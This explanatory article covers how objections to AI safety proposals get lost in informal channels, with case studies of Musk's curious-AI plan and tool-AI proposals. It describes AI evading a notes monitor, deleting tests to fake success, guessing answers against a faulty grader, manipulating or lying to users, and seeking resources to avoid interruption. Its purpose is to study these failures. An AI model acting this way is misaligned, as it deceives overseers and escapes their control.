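# How unexamined failure modes persist in informally circulated AI safety proposals

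## How AI safety proposals circulate and how objections get lost

An AI safety proposal is a suggested way of building, training or governing artificial intelligence so that it does not cause serious harm. Some concern laws or company rules, and many concern alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. One simple proposal is to have a separate program read everything a powerful AI writes down while it works, and halt the AI when the text shows a harmful plan.

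That proposal can be explained in one sentence, and so can a way it might go wrong. An AI that could carry out a harmful plan without writing it down would get past the monitor. This is a failure mode, a specific way in which a proposal, carried out as described, would not provide the intended safety. A counterexample is a concrete situation in which people follow the proposal and it still fails, such as the AI writing ordinary notes while it copies a file of passwords. If engineers hear the criticism, they may be able to repair the design. Otherwise, they may build the monitor and trust it.

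In most sciences, peer review helps find such faults, since other specialists assess a work before a journal or conference accepts it. Many safety proposals reach the people who might use them without this step, through conversation, interviews, blog and forum posts, social media and shared drafts. A good deal of careful criticism happens in these places too, but nobody is responsible for making sure it reaches everyone who has picked up the idea.

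### The channels

Speech is the least formal channel. A proposal made in a talk, podcast or press interview may reach a very large audience, but the speaker does not have to give enough detail for anyone to criticize it, or address objections afterwards.

Researchers also send each other drafts, often as Google Docs with comments in the margin. These comments can be sharp and detailed, but only people with the link see them. *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?*, a question posted to the discussion site LessWrong, points out that a comment can be lost when the writer disagrees with it, or has no room for it, and leaves it out of the public version.

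LessWrong is open to the public, and many alignment researchers post there. As *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes, moderators check every newcomer's first contribution, and readers then vote posts and comments up or down. In 2018 the LessWrong team opened the Alignment Forum, a linked site for specialists. About 50 to 100 members could post and comment there directly and promote other people's writing from LessWrong. According to the forum's 2021 guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify for membership. By then several hundred researchers had contributed roughly two thousand posts and nine thousand comments.

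In the Alignment Forum's early years, non-members could not answer comments there, even on posts they had co-authored. A researcher in that position complained about it in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. Since August 2021, outsiders have been able to submit work directly. The Forum promises them a decision within three days on its *AF Non Member Submission Success* page, and in the meantime anyone can comment on the submission on LessWrong. Even so, many experts stay away from both sites. *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* reports that the vast majority of the alignment researchers at one retreat did not participate, or participated much less than the writer would have liked. It suggests reasons such as harsh criticism and downvotes, but these are guesses, since nobody had asked the researchers.

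arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post preprints (papers that have not yet gone through peer review), is closer to ordinary science than forums and blogs are. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) reports that in October 2025, after a surge of AI-generated submissions, arXiv stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. A safety proposal that rests on argument alone may well count as a position paper, which would push it back towards forums and blogs.

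Regulators receive a lot of AI research before peer reviewers have finished with it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the research that people and organisations cited in public comments to regulators on AI. Preprints made up 1,867 of the 4,451 citations, or 41.9%. Of the 921 distinct preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the others had probably not had time to. The count covers all kinds of AI research, so it does not show how many of the citations were to safety proposals.

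Finally, some proposals appear on AI companies' blogs. Staff review these posts, but not always for unexamined failure modes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a journalist's report on the field, quotes a former OpenAI employee describing an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed papers and posts for unflattering implications. Most of the feedback from outside the research team was about appearances rather than rigour.

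Much AI safety research does go through review. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted safety papers at ten major conferences and found 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, surveyed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a large body of practical work on problems such as noisy data and deliberate attacks on AI systems. But they left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they call "central platforms" for certain communities. A count of accepted papers also cannot show how many proposals were never submitted.

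### Why researchers chose speed

The founders of the Alignment Forum wrote in 2018 that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. They thought an online forum offered "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They used the term in an unusual sense, in which the author publishes immediately and other researchers comment and vote afterwards if they choose.

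Time was the main consideration for many people. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". The pressure is greater for anyone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) to arrive soon. Jacob Hilton, who heads the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who thinks AGI is two years off will not want to stand around writing.

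The slow channels also did not seem worth the wait. Reviewing is hard and unpaid, and Transformer reports that overworked computer scientists hand the job to ChatGPT increasingly often, so much so that ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, added a statement condemning the practice. Qualified reviewers are also scarce. *An Alignment Journal*, written by the founders of a new journal for the field, describes peer review as undersupplied because reviewers get so little for it, and as particularly fragmented in alignment. In the comments on *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, a physicist with several peer-reviewed papers recalled only one useful piece of feedback from reviewers, the correction of a typo.

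In exchange, researchers got conversation. A former neuroscientist commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Publish or perish* called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown" and pointed out that experts discuss journal articles in private, while anyone can read the comments on a post. Another commenter, who writes about neuroscience without publishing in its journals, had sometimes read a peer-reviewed paper closely, contacted its author, and been told that only the author's collaborators and the referees had also read it that closely.

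In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023), an AI professor, retells conversations with safety researchers outside universities who said they did not submit papers because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write for machine learning venues, and were too busy. Krueger replied that they were missing people they did not know who might have useful expertise. Krueger also suggested that staying out of journals protects their research from more skilled people who would tear it apart. Several readers thought that was unfair and found it more likely that the paperwork was not worth the time. One commenter who writes for both journals and forums made a narrower point that is harder to dismiss, which is that people can easily believe their work is progress when reviewers would quickly have found that it duplicated something older or was not thought through.

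Nearly everyone in this dispute argues from personal experience, and the experiences may all be accurate. *An Alignment Journal*, written by the journal's founders, offers a way to reconcile them. It describes feedback in informal channels as very uneven, with a few papers attracting deep scrutiny while all but the most popular work often lacks expert review. A researcher whose posts draw good comments will think the system is excellent. Someone whose post gets little attention learns nothing about its flaws, and neither does the reader who finds it two years later and likes the idea. A proposal can also reach millions of people without any specialist examining it in detail, because popularity with the public is different from popularity among experts.

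### How outsiders describe the community

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, examined these habits with four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy: Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. Their paper, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in *First Monday* in 2024. Ahmed explains in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, that they started in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to see who did safety work. They then analysed four places where the community forms and produces its knowledge: web forums together with career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

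Their central finding is that these activities reinforce one another. Forums and career advice bring people in, and the forecasts, papers and prizes supply the claims those people discuss and build on. On the podcast, Ahmed describes people posting unreviewed research on web forums and, out of a sense of urgency, building on each other's work very quickly. Several later posts can therefore rely on a mistake in an early one before anyone with different training has seen it. Ahmed used the phrase "epistemic monoculture" for a 2025 talk, announced in the Science and Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). The phrase suggests a field where one way of arriving at knowledge has displaced the others.

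Funding can bring more people into AI safety without bringing in critics. In Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), a podcast discussion, Ahmed says that some computer science professors took Future Fund money to free themselves from teaching and did not ask what project was behind it. Ahmed and colleagues had also seen forum users advise each other to play down their links to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much of the field.

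The study has limits as evidence. It began with one funder's grants, so it will overrepresent people that funder likes. Ahmed is also an open critic of the field, much of which is dismissed as speculation in the podcast interviews. The study was meant to describe a culture, so it doesn't measure how often sound objections get lost there. Formal review can lose objections too, so it is not simply preferable to forums. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue in which the study appeared, told Hendrix that many of the issue's papers had struggled to get published because earlier reviewers disliked their discussion of power or found them too negative about the computing community.

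Transformer describes a similar picture, based on interviews with people in the field. A small set of donors pays for much of the research and for the courses that train new researchers. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024 (it is also Transformer's main funder). Researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. The report also includes a complaint from specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They say newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside a neural network, do not engage with mainstream academic venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. Newcomers could miss existing objections for the same reason.

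The people interviewed have a reasonable defence of the community's close ties. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been vetting applicants for a new team, said that working with someone you know is much easier than checking a stranger. Academics had for years dismissed alignment as what Krueger called "very fringe", so its researchers had few colleagues except each other. The report's sources generally thought that people handled their conflicts of interest in good faith, and the report credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with quick, detailed discussion that traditional venues rarely offer. These points explain why the community is close-knit and why its members value it, but they do less to address the worry about critics whom nobody in the community knows.

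### Organised scepticism and four ways to fall short of it

The sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science in a 1942 essay. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, lists them as open sharing of findings, respect for method over authority, disinterestedness, and organised scepticism. Organised scepticism means that a community exposes every claim to criticism, whoever made it.

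Forums share ideas openly, arguably better than journals that charge for access. They also have plenty of scepticism, but it isn't organised. No one assigns a critic to a post that nobody has read, and no one attaches the criticism to the idea when it moves on to a podcast or a policy paper. Formal publication does not solve this problem, since a pilot count by Navaie found that none of ten alignment papers cited independent verification.

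A flawed proposal can stay in use for quite different reasons, so it helps to distinguish four situations. The monitoring program from the beginning will be the example for all of them.

Perhaps nobody has looked for the flaw. The designers and their readers may never have asked whether an AI could act on a plan without writing it down, in which case only a deliberate search would find the flaw.

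Sometimes a flaw persists because the people using a proposal never heard that someone had already found it. The criticism may be in the margin of a private draft, in a comment thread that people who heard the idea in an interview will never read, or in another field's journals. In these cases, examining the proposal again would only turn up the same flaw.

Sometimes the users of a proposal hear an objection and don't answer it. They may be busy, think the objection is weak, or prefer not to draw attention to it. Without a reply, a citation or an admission, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the users heard the objection at all.

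The last situation is the most frustrating for people who make careful proposals. They answer the objection, perhaps by adding a condition such as using the monitor only for tasks too complicated to do without notes, but people keep circulating the original version because it is shorter and already familiar.

In each of these situations, the proposal has an unexamined failure mode, which is one that its users have not looked for, or have not dealt with even though someone pointed it out. A known objection is a criticism that was already public when someone made or repeated the proposal, even if that person did not know of it.

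Known objections can be wrong. For example, a critic might say that an AI will simply keep its plans out of its notes. A defender might reply that the most dangerous plans have too many steps for the AI to carry out without notes, much as most people need paper for long division. If the defender is right, the objection fails in the cases that matter most, and engineers who ignored it lost nothing. Someone therefore still has to work out whether an ignored objection is correct before counting it as a flaw in the proposal.

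## Elon Musk's proposal for a maximally curious, truth-seeking AI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, launched the AI company xAI in July 2023. He explained its approach to safety in live audio discussions on Twitter and has repeated it in interviews since. The company would build an AI whose main goal is to understand the universe. Musk argues that such an AI would not get rid of people because it would find them interesting.

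Musk had presented a shorter version on Fox News that April, while describing a planned chatbot called TruthGPT. techyes' *Elon musk truthgpt ai chatgpt* reports that he thought an AI that cared about understanding the universe was "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe".

### The argument of July 2023

At xAI's launch discussion on 14 July, Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, meaning it would keep trying to narrow the gap between what it believes and what is true. His central claim was that to a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than people), "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He argued that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together are probably less interesting than humanity, and that even Mars, which he loves, is dull compared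 with an Earth with people on it.

Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers can build an AI whose overriding aim is to understand the universe.
2. A superintelligence with that aim will find humanity more interesting than its absence.
3. It will preserve whatever it finds more interesting.
4. It will therefore preserve humanity.

Musk argued for the claim about interest but mostly took the other two premises for granted. His conclusion is also vague, because preserving humanity could mean anything from helping everyone flourish to keeping a few people alive.

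NBC San Diego reports that Musk preferred curiosity to explicit moral rules because someone would have to decide whose morality the rules should follow. Musk also worried about what some people call the Waluigi problem, after a Nintendo character who is the opposite of the heroic Luigi. An AI that has learned exactly what good behaviour is has also learned what the opposite is, and a small change might flip it from one to the other. According to a machine transcript on Readwise, Musk thought truth was safe from this because nobody can invert physics. He also cited HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to take its crew to a monolith without telling them about it, and decides to deliver them dead. Musk concluded that developers should never force an AI to lie.

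In the same discussion, Musk called for two other safety measures: government regulation and an off switch in Tesla's humanoid robots that no software update could disable. He also said that xAI welcomed criticism, and a detailed critique appeared three days later.

### The fruit-fly objection

Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in AI safety, published *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* on Astral Codex Ten on 17 July 2023. He liked the spirit of the proposal and allowed that it might be a first draft. One of his two objections was that being interested in something is different from caring about it, since many scientists are fascinated by fruit flies but seldom do anything that benefits them.

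A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half the world miserable as a control group. Happy people might interest it only for a while. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. Leaving society intact may also be an inefficient way to study it. The AI could dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles, and from then on run simulations that use few resources.

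These objections challenge the premise that the AI will preserve what interests it. Alexander also doubts that the AI would keep finding humans the most interesting thing available. Musk compared humanity with Mars, but a superintelligence could compare it with anything it could make, including a species of intelligent lizard-people.

The proposal includes no reason to expect that a curious AI would study humanity without interfering. Musk could reply that it might let humanity's future unfold in order to learn from it, just as a primatologist who wants to know how chimpanzees live in the wild tries not to disturb them. But other biologists keep animals in laboratories, and the AI might act more like them. An AI that refused to interfere might also watch a plague without helping, because it could learn from the plague.

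A more effective reply would be to give the AI a second goal, such as wanting people to live well. Alexander does not object to curiosity as one goal among several. But someone would then have to decide what living well means, which brings back the question of whose morality to use.

### The training objection

Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to make a maximally curious AI. Developers direct AI systems partly through reinforcement learning, rewarding some behaviour and penalizing other behaviour. If xAI rewarded every action that looked curious, then even if the AI, after long training, uncovered lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sent probes to Neptune's moons, and passed every test of curiosity, its developers still would not know what goals it was pursuing.

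Perhaps the AI wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. That goal would send it to Guatemala and Neptune, but once it was powerful enough it might empty the solar system, because an empty one is easy to know completely. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate what it is studying. If it measured interest by mathematical complexity, it might prefer random noise to people. Goals that produce the same behaviour in every training situation earn the same rewards, so the rewards cannot determine which of them the AI learns. Some other feature of the training may determine this, but the developers do not know which goal will result.

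If Alexander is right, the argument fails at its first step, and what a truly curious AI would do no longer matters. Musk's best answer is that every other company has the same problem, as Alexander agrees. Curiosity would then only need to be a safer target than the alternatives, but Alexander thinks it is a worse one. An AI that follows orders is useful for office work today, so companies can find its faults while it is still weak. Musk could also order an obedient AI to try being maximally curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas an AI with curiosity as its only goal would have no reason to stop. This comparison is persuasive only if developers can make an AI obedient, which is open to the same doubt. Alexander accepts this and recommends basic research on getting AI to follow any orders at all.

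The Waluigi problem doesn't justify choosing curiosity as the goal either. If a small change can flip a goal, it could flip this one and produce an AI that prefers boring moon rocks to people. Musk is right that nobody can invert physics, but an AI's attitude to physics could be inverted. Alexander also saw little evidence in 2023 that such flips were common. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against praising Nazis, and when Alexander tried to get it to say good things about Hitler, it refused.

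### Truth, politics and the Grok incident

Over the next two years Musk talked less about curiosity and more about political honesty. In *Musk Reiterates Concerns ‘Extremely Dangerous’ Approach to AI*, a post on the partisan site NewsBusters, Perkins (2024) reports that Musk warned in May 2024 that big technology companies might put "political correctness" ahead of "truth", and called this a "major concern" again in September. This continues the HAL argument but does not answer either of Alexander's objections, since an AI could tell the truth about everything and still treat people as fruit flies.

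In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok gave critics a real case to discuss when it posted antisemitic accusations and praise of Hitler on X (formerly Twitter) and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. The company stopped Grok from posting text while engineers looked for a fix. According to techyes' *Grok 4 x ai elon musk live demo*, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. At the launch of the next version, Grok 4, the same week, he said that the most important thing for an AI was to be "maximally truth-seeking".

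Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had criticized Musk's plan before the incident in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they return to it in an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They say the plan misfired for the most basic reason they had given, that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. Musk wanted a straight-talking truth-seeker and got a system that flattered its users and sometimes answered as if it were Musk. He tried changing the standing instructions that Grok receives before each conversation, then complained that the trouble lay deeper, in the underlying model. He next proposed training new versions on cleaner data. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this will work either, because training an AI to seek truth does not make it care about truth in a way that lasts as it becomes more intelligent.

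The incident is some evidence for the training objection, but it is limited. Musk's own explanation supports the objection, since a system that is too eager to please has learned something other than truth-seeking. But the immediate trigger was a badly chosen instruction, and one failure in a 2025 chatbot cannot show that later training will also fail. A chatbot's posts are even weaker evidence of what a superintelligence would want.

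The incident did not test the fruit-fly objection, because Grok was not maximally curious and had no power over whether humanity survived. Yudkowsky and Soares also treat the two problems separately. They argue that an AI that did care about truth above everything, which nobody has built, would be lethal because happy, free people are an inefficient use of resources for producing truths.

Musk sounded relaxed about the larger danger that month. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports him saying that AI would "most likely" be good for people and that he wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes how xAI released the model without a system card, the safety report that AI companies normally publish with a new model. Outsiders therefore had no system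 card to show them how xAI had tested Grok 4.

### Musk's answers in 2026

It is hard to tell from Musk's public statements before February 2026 whether he had ignored the objections or never heard them. That month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put versions of both objections to him in person, without mentioning Alexander.

Patel began by pointing out that people try to understand the universe but do not help chimpanzees spread through it. Musk replied that people have created protected zones for chimpanzees and have chosen not to exterminate them. That is fairly weak support for the proposal. People have also destroyed chimpanzees' forests and used chimpanzees in medical experiments, and they set up the reserves largely because they cared about the animals, which is the attitude Alexander says curiosity does not guarantee. When Patel asked whether a reserve was the best people could hope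 for, Musk said that Grok would care about expanding human civilization, and that he would remind it to. Such a reminder adds a second goal, chosen by Musk, which again raises the question of whose morality to use.

Patel also asked why an AI would find people more interesting than whatever else it could make out of the same atoms. Musk first said, "But we're more interesting than rocks." He then argued that eliminating humanity would provide material for only slightly more robots, all much the same, while the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. This is the best reply he has given, since it offers a curious AI a reason to leave people alone even when it could use their resources. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that an AI that dislikes identical robots can make different ones. An AI that is maximizing something will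 also look for the best option available, so it isn't enough for people to be more interesting than rocks. Musk's reply also doesn't address the possibility Alexander raised in 2023, that the AI might scan everyone, keep the information and dispose of the people.

Patel made a related point by citing the physicists of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, who were good at finding the truth about physics while working for terrible governments. Musk replied that they were stuck in systems they could not escape. That may excuse some of them, but it does not show that skill at physics makes a person or an AI care about people.

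Musk told Patel that these were "only probabilities" and that people would not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. He went further in an October 2026 interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, which the Chinese outlet TMTPost published in translated excerpts as *马斯克最新访谈*. Musk repeated that a curious AI would want to support humanity and see what becomes of it, but also said that an AI a million times more intelligent than people probably would not care about them, and might leave them to live much as people leave chimpanzees in the jungle. This was a much less comforting conclusion than the one he drew from nearly the same premises in 2023, when he called a curious AI "pro-humanity".

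On the training objection, Patel asked about reward hacking, in which an AI earns its reward by cheating. For example, a coding model might delete the test its program is supposed to pass and report success. "Reality is the best verifier," Musk said, because a badly designed rocket blows up no matter what its designer claims. A test flight shows whether the rocket works, but an AI with any of Alexander's unwanted goals could also build a working rocket. Patel made a similar point, that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it was doing.

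Musk then proposed what he called debuggers, tools for tracing a mistake or an attempt at deception back through the AI's individual neurons to the stage of training that caused it. This is a more relevant answer, because tools that could reveal an AI's goals would let developers distinguish real curiosity from an imitation. But a member of the xAI team had already said at the 2023 launch, before Alexander's post, that understanding how advanced AI works inside was part of the safety plan. In 2026 Musk thought the problem was solvable, which means xAI had not yet solved it. Mowshowitz worries that Musk would go on to train the AI against whatever the tools revealed, which could teach it to hide its thinking, and adds that xAI's former safety team has left. Musk responded to the departures by saying that safety is everyone's job at the company.

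Musk gave a small example of the training problem at an event for Tesla owners on 10 October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题 未来可能报复人类* (2026), he had been reading records of Grok's training and found that the grading program sometimes marked correct answers wrong. Grok then tried one answer after another to find one that would pass. In those cases, a company that had set out to reward truth was rewarding whatever the grader would accept. Musk thought Grok's reasoning read like that of a person with a gun to their head, and he urged developers to treat AI more kindly in case a superintelligence came to resent them.

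## Tool AI: a proposal that returns in new versions

Musk's plan depends on giving an AI the right goal. Other proposals try to avoid that problem by building an AI that only answers questions or makes predictions, and leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. Researchers have proposed versions of this idea under several names since at least 2011. The main objections were public, at least in outline, by the end of 2012.

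### Karnofsky's tool

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in the LessWrong post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI. The institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked, wanted to find out how to give a superintelligence "Friendly" goals, meaning goals in harmony with what people want. Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because nobody could test it before switching it on. He also thought the institute had ignored a safer option.

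Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change it or ignore it. He called software like this a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user the action, its probable results, and the alternatives that also score well. Programmers can separate the calculating from the acting in nearly all modern software, so Karnofsky expected that they could build a very intelligent system and leave out the acting. Such a system would have no goal that depended on what the user did next, and so no reason to trick anyone.

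Karnofsky had tried out the idea in a 2011 conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, and GiveWell (2011) posted a transcript. By the time of the LessWrong post, he had heard and answered several objections. Some people said a self-improving AI would have to be an agent, and he replied that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop. Others said an AI would have to act to collect data, and he replied that a tool could work with the data it had and explain what else it needed.

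He complained that the institute had published almost nothing about tools. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints, including this one, were either correct or had never been clearly answered in writing. Yudkowsky was less apologetic in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He wrote that many clever people had obvious solutions to AI risk, all of them different. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AIs that value a certain kind of complexity in what they sense. Yudkowsky argued that a small institute could not be expected to answer every such idea in advance. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't show whether a tool would be safe, the question he spent most of the reply on.

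### Advice that is dangerous to follow

Yudkowsky's first worry was that people could not check the tool's advice. A tool might output a DNA sequence described as producing a protein that cures cancer, and in 2012 nobody could have worked out whether the protein would even fold as described. Programs can now predict the folded shapes of many proteins, but a scientist who uses one to check the advice is trusting a second AI.

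Programmers could try to fix this by scoring the tool on how well users understand its explanations. The tool would then choose its words for their effect on a person, which can go badly wrong. One LessWrong commenter imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If programmers instead scored the tool on how well things turn out for the patient, it could lie whenever a lie led to a better outcome.

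Karnofsky answered in the comments that a tool could explain its plans by a fixed procedure that pursues no goal. He described a tool built on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no real computer could run in full. Programmers would have it calculate its best plan, print the plan in readable form and answer questions about the effects. They would adjust the program until the plans looked safe, and only then carry one out.

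Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, and that its internal models of the world could take any form, so there would be nothing readable to print. He also doubted that a fixed procedure could decide which effects to mention. Suppose one of two ways to get someone's grandmother out of a burning house would destroy her music collection. A tool without the information that music matters to people might not mention the loss. If it listed every effect, the list would be too long for the user to finish.

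This is a strong answer to the AIXI version, but Yudkowsky said that other designs need not share AIXI's faults. His own plans also involved keeping parts of an AI readable to its programmers, which he guessed might be 30% of the total difficulty. Karnofsky was more optimistic because developers had managed this before with software such as Google Maps, which presents calculations nobody could follow as a map anyone can read. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in a contest to predict Netflix users' film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and offered almost no way to explain its choices. Karnofsky suspected that its developers did have good ways of seeing why it recommended a film, and said he might look into it. The exchange ended with that factual question unsettled.

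A tool that explains itself perfectly could still recommend something dangerous. *Tools want to become agents* (2014), which uses "want" figuratively, considers a tool that has to find the best plan using whatever resources its owner has. The most useful of those resources may be the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act on its own. The owner can refuse that plan, but Gwern Branwen points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

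### Planning inside the predictor

Karnofsky had pictured the calculation as a loop that runs through all possible actions and scores each one. Yudkowsky objected that no computer could do this for hard problems such as the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by inventing new methods, because there are too many sequences of moves to try them all. A tool that found better plans than people can would need to do similar research, deciding what to investigate and writing programs of its own.

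In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Gwern quotes at length, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a tool AI might become dangerous. A sufficiently capable program might plan its own search for an answer. It could find that the search would go better with more computers and nobody to interrupt it, and then act to get both. Its programmers would have asked only for a solution, not for any action in the world.

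The program would still need a way to act. If it can only display text, it cannot buy computers itself, although it might persuade someone else to. The objection is therefore more serious for a tool that can run code or use the internet, as many real question-answering systems can.

Gwern considered the danger mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, proved good at playing the part of an agent after learning only to predict text. This shows that a predictor can imitate something with goals, but not that the predictor has goals of its own, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. The most recent version of the tool proposal depends heavily on this distinction.

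### Why people would prefer agents

The third objection is that people will build agents anyway because agents are more useful. Karnofsky had heard a version of it in 2012, in which rival teams race for power. He replied that anyone who released a powerful agent for that reason would be ignoring ordinary caution and would ignore the institute's theories too. He proposed security measures to stop such people. Yudkowsky pointed out that a lot of ordinary software acts without asking. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, for example, because getting the driver's approval would be more trouble than it was worth.

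Gwern turned this into a fuller economic argument using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a trading program takes one second to choose a trade and a person takes another second to approve it. Even if engineers make the program instantaneous, the process only becomes twice as fast, because the person still needs a second. The better the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person.

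People may eventually make the results worse too. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. It can often do better by choosing what to learn from. For example, a program trained on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat can request more cat photos. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, reached professional strength by training on human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

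This second argument is weaker than it looks, because Gwern's definition of an action is very broad. It includes a program's choice of which part of an image to examine and AlphaGo's moves in practice games played inside a computer. Karnofsky could accept all of this and still call the finished system a tool, provided people carried out its suggestions. The examples show that a system learns better when it can choose what to study, but most of them do not show that it must act in the outside world. The economic argument does not depend on this definition, since customers want the system to make the trade or complete the journey.

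Even Google Maps is a doubtful example of a tool. Gwern notes that Google probably tests changes on its users constantly, learns from how they respond, and earns advertising revenue when they use Maps more. Drivers who follow the directions also change the traffic that later directions must account for.

### Drexler's services

Bostrom had also argued that, in practice, nobody could write a separate program for every task in a modern economy. Some of the tasks would have changed by the time the programmers finished.

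Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way around this. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from how people produce AI systems today, through research and development. In slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he describes research and development as a collection of tasks that AI can gradually take over, with each automated task helping to automate the next. Eventually AI services can create a new service whenever someone needs one, and Drexler counts this as general intelligence. A company that wanted a vaccine might use one service to search the literature, another to design molecules and a third to plan the trials, so no single system would need to pursue the whole project as its own goal.

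This is a good answer to Bostrom's difficulty, because people no longer have to write all the programs. Drexler's answer to the economic objection is more complicated. He accepts agents as one kind of product but denies that they are "a natural or necessary engine of progress" (from the report, as quoted in *Comprehensive AI Services*), so companies could sell plenty of agents without proving him wrong. Gwern, however, reads Drexler as predicting that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents, which would be much easier to prove wrong. The slides call the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". If agents spread, the description may still be accurate, but the model offers less reassurance about safety.

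The services model also leaves the danger of bad advice in place. Each service might do its own job properly while the combination does harm, and a customer with access to every service could order an agent. Drexler's readers have raised agents so often that he felt he had to address the subject. According to a commenter in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of these concerns was "assumed, not debated". The model did get some careful scrutiny in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written by a reader who had discussed it with Drexler several times and revised a summary of it after hearing his comments, but remained sceptical of many of the conclusions.

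### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed version, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. Its world model would produce many theories that could account for the available data and give more weight to those that are simple and fit well. Its inference machine would take a question and a possible answer and return the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories.

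Suppose a company asks an AI system whether releasing a new chemical would harm a river. The system gives 70% of the weight to a theory that puts the chance of harm at 2%, and 30% to a theory that puts it at 60%. The overall chance of harm is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 19%. A system that used only the likelier theory would have reported 2%, and the company might have released the chemical.

The system would also distinguish "someone wrote that the chemical is safe" from "the chemical is safe". Today's language models learn to continue human text, which includes lies and mistakes. A Scientist AI would use what people write as evidence for estimating what is true.

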